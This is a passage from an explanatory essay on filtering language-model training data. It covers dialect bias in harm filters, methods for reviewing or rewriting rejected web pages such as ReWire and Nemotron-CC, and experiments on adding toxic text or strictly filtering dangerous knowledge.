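The study does not report accuracy on harmful prompts separately, but the other figures imply it. In the first row, the false-alarm gap averages 11.47 points across five dialects. Standard English presumably had almost no false alarms, so the rate across all six varieties was about 9.6%. Harmless prompts are 52% of the test set, so false alarms alone produce an error rate of 5.0%, which accounts for all of the reported error. The retrained filter must therefore have caught nearly every harmful prompt in every variety.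 The same calculation works for the three rows at 99.5%. Balancing therefore cut false alarms without letting more harmful prompts through.

The evidence comparing the methods is much weaker. Kim and colleagues attribute most of GroupDRO's gain at 99.5% to its balanced batches, because the worst-group objective added almost nothing. But worst-group accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points, so with ten runs per method, the 6-point lead of balanced batches over ordinary training could be chance. The experiment does establish a large difference between training on standard English alone and training on balanced data.

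Even when the training set was 99% standard English and contained only about 42 dialect prompts, or eight for each dialect, ordinary training brought the gap in false alarms down to 0.12 points. Real filters will probably be harder to fix, because a classifier can score close to 100% on this data by learning to tell its two sources apart. The harmless prompts all began as captions from COCO, which GPT-5.4 expanded into lists of photographic details, while the harmful ones came from a different collection. Harmless prompts about knives or nudity in art would be a harder test, and the dialect penalty might also be harder to remove there.

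Each method needs labelled dialect data that a developer may not have. Balanced data needs as many labelled examples from every dialect as from standard English, here about 690 each. The researchers consider this impractical for marginalised dialects, and they produced their own examples by machine translation. Balanced batches and GroupDRO can work with far fewer examples, but they need some from every group, and with only a few the model sees the same text repeatedly. At 99.5% standard English, each combination of dialect and label had about two prompts, and balanced batches would have shown each prompt around 500 times in three passes.

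All three methods also need reliable labels for both dialect and harm. In this experiment, the researchers knew the dialect of each version because they had created it, and each version kept the original's harm label. With collected text, dialect labels might come from a classifier like the one that confused Lil Wayne's name with grammar. Research cited by Deas and colleagues shows that people's prejudices can lead them to label African American English as toxic, and a filter trained on more of those labels would learn the prejudice more thoroughly.

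Users of some filters cannot correct them by retraining. Only OpenAI can rebalance the data behind its moderation filter. A blocklist has no training data, so its users can only edit the list or stop using it.

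## Bringing rejected text back: rewriting and re-admission

A developer who can't retrain a blocklist can still go back to the documents it removed. Reweighting adds no new text, and a quota adds some only by admitting documents that failed the filter. Unless the developer collects text elsewhere, anything more the model learns about a group has to come from the rejected documents, and some of those may be what the filter was meant to remove.

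Re-admission takes three forms. People or a model can review the rejected documents and return the ones they approve. A developer can return documents unchanged, as OpenAI in effect did when it loosened the filters for DALL·E 3. Or a language model can rewrite the documents before the developer returns them.

### Reviewing the rejects

In the running example, returning 6,000 of group B's rejected documents brings B back to 20% of the data. Suppose that 70% of those documents are harmless, and that a review would catch 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly reject 10% of the harmless ones.

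| | Good documents returned | Bad documents returned | Good for each bad one | B's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 unchanged | 4,200 | 1,800 | 2.3 | 20% |
| Only those that pass the review | 3,780 | 180 | 21 | 16.6% |

Whether the review is worth the effort depends on how much harm a bad document does. If one bad document cancels the benefit of ten good ones, returning all 6,000 does more harm than good, but returning only those that pass review is a net benefit. The developer would have to review about 9,100 documents to reach 20% this way.

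The result depends as much on the 70% share of false positives among the rejected documents as on the reviewer's accuracy. If that share were only 10%, the same review would return 540 good documents and 540 bad ones. A developer should therefore estimate it first by reading a random sample of the rejects. For a blocklist, 70% is plausible. Dodge and colleagues found that clusters of mostly sexual documents made up less than a third of what C4's blocklist removed, though the other clusters weren't necessarily harmless.

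In *Nemotron-CC*, which describes NVIDIA's English web dataset of the same name, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) used a model to decide which pages to exempt from filtering. In 13 snapshots of Common Crawl, a standard set of heuristic filters removed 424 billion of 1,804 billion tokens, including 23 billion that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as high quality. Models with 8 billion parameters scored 54.1% on MMLU when the filters were applied to all their training data, 55.5% with no filters, and 57.5% when highly rated pages were exempt. Their average on eight other tests hardly changed.

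So reviewing the pages a filter rejects can work better than either keeping the filter or dropping it, at least on exam questions. But the classifier that reviews them has its own skew. African American English is far rarer in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, so if a punctuation rule removed a page in this dialect, the classifier would seldom re-admit it.

Using several classifiers helps a little. For the final dataset, Su and colleagues scored each page with three classifiers and kept the highest score, so a page needs a high score from only one of them. This put 25% of the tokens in the high-quality category, compared with 9–14% for each classifier alone, and models trained on that 25% scored slightly better on average. However, two of the three classifiers rate educational value, so a page that neither teaches nor explains anything may still score low on all three.

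### ReWire: rewriting every page

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, propose a method called ReWire for pages that contain something useful but present it badly. It has four steps:

1. Start with Common Crawl pages that have already passed rule-based filters and deduplication. Pages that failed a rule, for length or repetition, for example, never return.
2. Have Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, rewrite every page. The prompt presents the page as an AI assistant's draft. It asks the model to work out the draft's purpose, plan how an expert would achieve it, and write an improved version without noise or digressions.
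3. Score the rewrites with a new classifier and keep the top 10%. Its examples of good text are synthetic instructions with answers, and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations.
4. Mix these with the top 10% of the original pages, as scored by a similar classifier.

About 82% of the rewrites that pass come from pages outside the original top 10%, so in a mix that is half rewrites, rewrites of rejected pages make up roughly 41% of the training data. The 82% is not remarkably high, because it would be 90% if a rewrite's score were unrelated to the original's, since 90% of the pages are outside the top 10%.

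The figure also doesn't show how many rejected pages get back in. If each selection contains a tenth of the pages, about 9% of the rejected pages have a rewrite that passes, compared with about 18% of pages from the original top tenth.

Nguyen and colleagues trained models of three sizes and averaged their scores on 22 tests, on a scale where random guessing gets zero:

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
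|---|---|---|---|
| Best tenth of the original pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best fifth of the original pages | 28.2 | 36.3 | not reported |
| Best tenth of the rewrites | 27.0 | 31.7 | not reported |
| Both tenths, in equal parts | 29.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Both tenths, 60% originals and 40% rewrites | not reported | 37.5 | not reported |
| Best tenth of a pool twice as large | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

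The second row re-admits the next tenth of the pages without rewriting them, which didn't help. Adding rewrites improved results by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points at the three model sizes, and the mix beat a pool with twice as many original pages. The researchers conclude that the benefit grows with model size. The evidence for that is thin, because the 1.3-point gain at 3 billion parameters depends on a mix tuned for that model. With equal parts, the gain was only 0.2.

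It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the rejected pages. The 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU accuracy rose from 32.6% to 44.7%, while doubling the pool raised it only to 35.6%. The rewriter is ten times as large as that model, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it can add knowledge of its own. In one of their examples, the original page is nonsense mixed with search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". The rewrite, which ReWire counts as a recycled page, is a clear guide to three ways of putting a spreadsheet into OneNote, and almost all of its wording comes from Llama.

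Asking Llama to write about the same topics without seeing the pages would separate the two sources. Nguyen and colleagues compared models on truthfulness, and those trained with rewrites did better, so invented facts don't seem to have done much damage overall.

Rewriting on this scale is expensive. Producing 100 billion tokens took about 88,000 hours on H100 processors, and the researchers produced about 400 billion.

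*RePro* (2025), a later project, trained its own rewriter to stay closer to the original text. Under its quality thresholds, only 31% of the high-quality rewrites from simple prompting came from low-quality pages, compared with 39% and 42.5% for two earlier methods. *RePro* reports a higher share for its own rewriter. These figures aren't comparable with ReWire's 82%, because they depend on where each project sets its thresholds. *RePro* also found that high-quality rewrites alone were better training data than high-quality originals alone, which ReWire did not find. Both projects got their best results by combining the two.

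### Nemotron-CC: paraphrasing the lowest tier

Su and colleagues sorted their pages into five quality tiers and rewrote the lowest, which held 403 billion tokens. They asked Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia. They then removed incomplete rewrites, stock openings and rewrites of fewer than 50 tokens, but did not score the remaining text for quality again. This left 336 billion tokens, about 5% of the finished 6.3-trillion-token dataset.

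The same project produced over four times as much synthetic text from its best pages, including summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. Counting each rewrite with its source, the tiers changed as follows:

| Quality tier of the source page | Share of the original tokens | Share after adding the rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 12.6% | 33% |
| Middle three | 78.2% | 55% |
| Lowest | 9.2% | 12% |

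Rewriting raised the lowest tier's share of the dataset slightly and the highest tier's share greatly, so a group whose pages mostly score in the middle probably lost share.

To test the paraphrases, Su and colleagues trained two models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one with the original low-quality pages and one with the rewritten ones. The rewrites raised average accuracy on ten tests from 52.5% to 54.0%. However, MMLU accuracy fell from 48.2% to 47.1%, and Su and colleagues suggest that the rewriter may have introduced misinformation. They did not check the rewrites for accuracy or loss of diversity, and they tested only one model size. When they trained a model for 15 trillion tokens to demonstrate the dataset, they left out the lowest tier, including its rewrites.

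A large rewriter allowed to add material improved MMLU scores a lot, while a small one instructed to paraphrase did not. This is consistent with the suspicion about ReWire, but the projects differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Whose writing comes back

Both projects measure benchmark scores, but neither reports which dialects, regions or communities the returned pages came from. Each page is rewritten and, in ReWire, also filtered by a classifier that learned to score tidy explanations higher. Either step could remove the same writing as the original filter.

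Even if pages from every group returned equally, each group's style of writing might not. In the version of the example where 75% of B's documents are informal, 3,000 formal and 1,000 informal documents survive. Returning 6,000 rejected documents at random brings the informal share of B to about 63%. If a model first rewrites them in formal prose, B still has 10,000 documents and 20% of the data, but only 10% of its documents are informal. The correction would appear to have worked in an audit by web address, but an audit by dialect would show almost no change in the amount of informal writing.

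No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the loss of dialect, style or viewpoint in a rewritten training corpus. The evidence from other kinds of text is discouraging:

- *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) had language models rewrite essays, political speeches and other texts. The originals varied more in linguistic complexity than the rewrites, whether the prompt asked for clarity, polish, formality or something else.
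- *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models preferred standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. Differences in sentence structure triggered the preference most strongly. The study used tweets, and it tested what models prefer in conversation, not what they do to web pages.
- *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) offers an argument rather than a test. Training on generated text tends to eliminate rare forms, and the words and constructions that make a dialect distinctive are often rare.

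ReWire's prompt makes such losses likely because it tells the model to improve readability and remove noise. One of the published originals, a badly written article about surgery without blood transfusions, contains stray Serbian phrases about heart examinations that look like link spam. The rewrite rightly leaves them out, but the same instruction could lead a model to drop the second language from a bilingual writer's page.

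The nearest test on a training corpus concerns toxicity. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B, the model used in ReWire, to rewrite the toxic sentences in a small corpus (3.39% of the total). Models trained on the result performed slightly better but were barely less biased. Deleting the toxic sentences instead reduced bias significantly and lowered performance slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance about as much but did not reduce bias to the same extent. The paper suggests, but did not test, that the rewriter may have introduced its own style and biases. That possibility is a reason not to assume that a rewritten document is neutral.

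### Adding toxic text unchanged

Returning rejected text unchanged avoids all of this because it preserves the writing exactly, but it also brings back every bad document. How much harm those documents do is partly an empirical question, and two sets of experiments have addressed it for toxic text.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 without the blocklist. They scored each document with Perspective, a tool that estimates how toxic a text is, and removed those above a cut-off. The strictest filter kept 61% of the data and lowered results on question answering by an average of 2.7%. A milder one, which kept 86%, lowered them by 1.2%. Models trained on the filtered data produced less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents,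 produced the models that recognised toxicity best.

Because stricter filters also left less data, Longpre and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the loss came from removing toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data, in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each level.

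Their hypothesis concerns how a model represents toxicity internally. A network has more features to represent than dimensions to put them in, so the directions for different features overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, its *entanglement* is its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along some unrelated feature. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as Li and colleagues added examples of it. They expected toxicity to become less entangled in the same way, which should make it easier to suppress without side effects.

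Their simpler test in Olmo-1B measured how well a linear classifier could detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component of the network. Average accuracy was only about one point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none. But more heads reached high accuracy, and a developer would use those heads to control the model.

The researchers then tried several ways to make the finished models less toxic. *Steering* shifts the activity of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on example answers, and *DPO* trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Each cell lists toxicity on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, then the model's loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for all three.

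| | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 / 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 / 2.71 |
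| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 / 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before any correction, but less toxic after each correction. With steering, the best results came from about 10% 4chan data, and toxicity rose again above that level.

Comparing the models at the same steering strength makes the 4chan model look better than it should, because medium and strong steering damage its general ability more. When both models have a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, the 4chan model scores 8.2 on ToxiGen and the clean model scores 19.8, but they are about equal on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 and 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing, because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell by more than half with almost no extra loss.

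General ability hardly changed. The average over eight tests stayed between 51% and 52% for every mix, and MMLU accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan data and 32.1% with 10%. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so a model this small can't show much harm or benefit on it.

In the example, returning all 6,000 documents would make bad text 3.6% of the data, well below Li and colleagues' 10%. Their result suggests that a developer who corrects the model afterwards could tolerate that much ordinary toxicity. It doesn't suggest the same for a developer who releases a model without further training. It also applies only to the 1,800 bad documents, because 4chan posts don't restore the dialect or topics in the other 4,200.

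### Where strict filtering does better

Other recent work aims to keep harmful text out, or at least to limit what the model learns from it. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) traces a model's toxic output to particular tokens in the training data and suppresses their influence during training. This reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with ordinary training, and up to threefold compared with methods such as DPO. It is a direct alternative to Li and colleagues' approach, but neither study tested the other's method.

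The case for filtering is stronger for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats and produced models that remained ignorant of the subject even after people tampered with them. It also discusses why filtering seems to work less well for toxicity, citing Li and colleagues' finding that models trained on toxic data can resist some attacks better. (Under strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts with the 4chan model and 46% with the clean one, a gap of 15 prompts that could be chance.) *Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering can build lasting safeguards against unwanted knowledge, but that a model may need some understanding of harmful behavior to avoid it. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words more easily than it can reconstruct a laboratory procedure it has never read.

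Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and the largest filtered models needed 7,000 times as much compute as unfiltered ones to learn the same amount about medicine. The filtered models could still be trained to respond appropriately to medical questions, which counts against the idea that a model must be trained on a subject before it can learn to handle it safely.

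Their method also offers a compromise for re-admission because it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, and it harmed other abilities less. Applied to C4's blocklist, the method would restore a long article that contained one listed word and remove only that word. This would recover most of the lost text, but the training data would still lack examples of how people use the listed words. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) instead rephrases harmful passages to explain why they are harmful, then returns them to the training data. This keeps historical and scientific facts but puts them in the rewriter's voice.

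How to re-admit text therefore depends on what the filter was for. If a blocklist removed a dialect along with some swearing, returning documents unchanged after a light review preserves the writing, and any swearing that gets back in is probably tolerable. If the filter targets instructions for making weapons, even the 180 bad documents that slip past a good review may be too many, and the developer may have to find the group's writing elsewhere.
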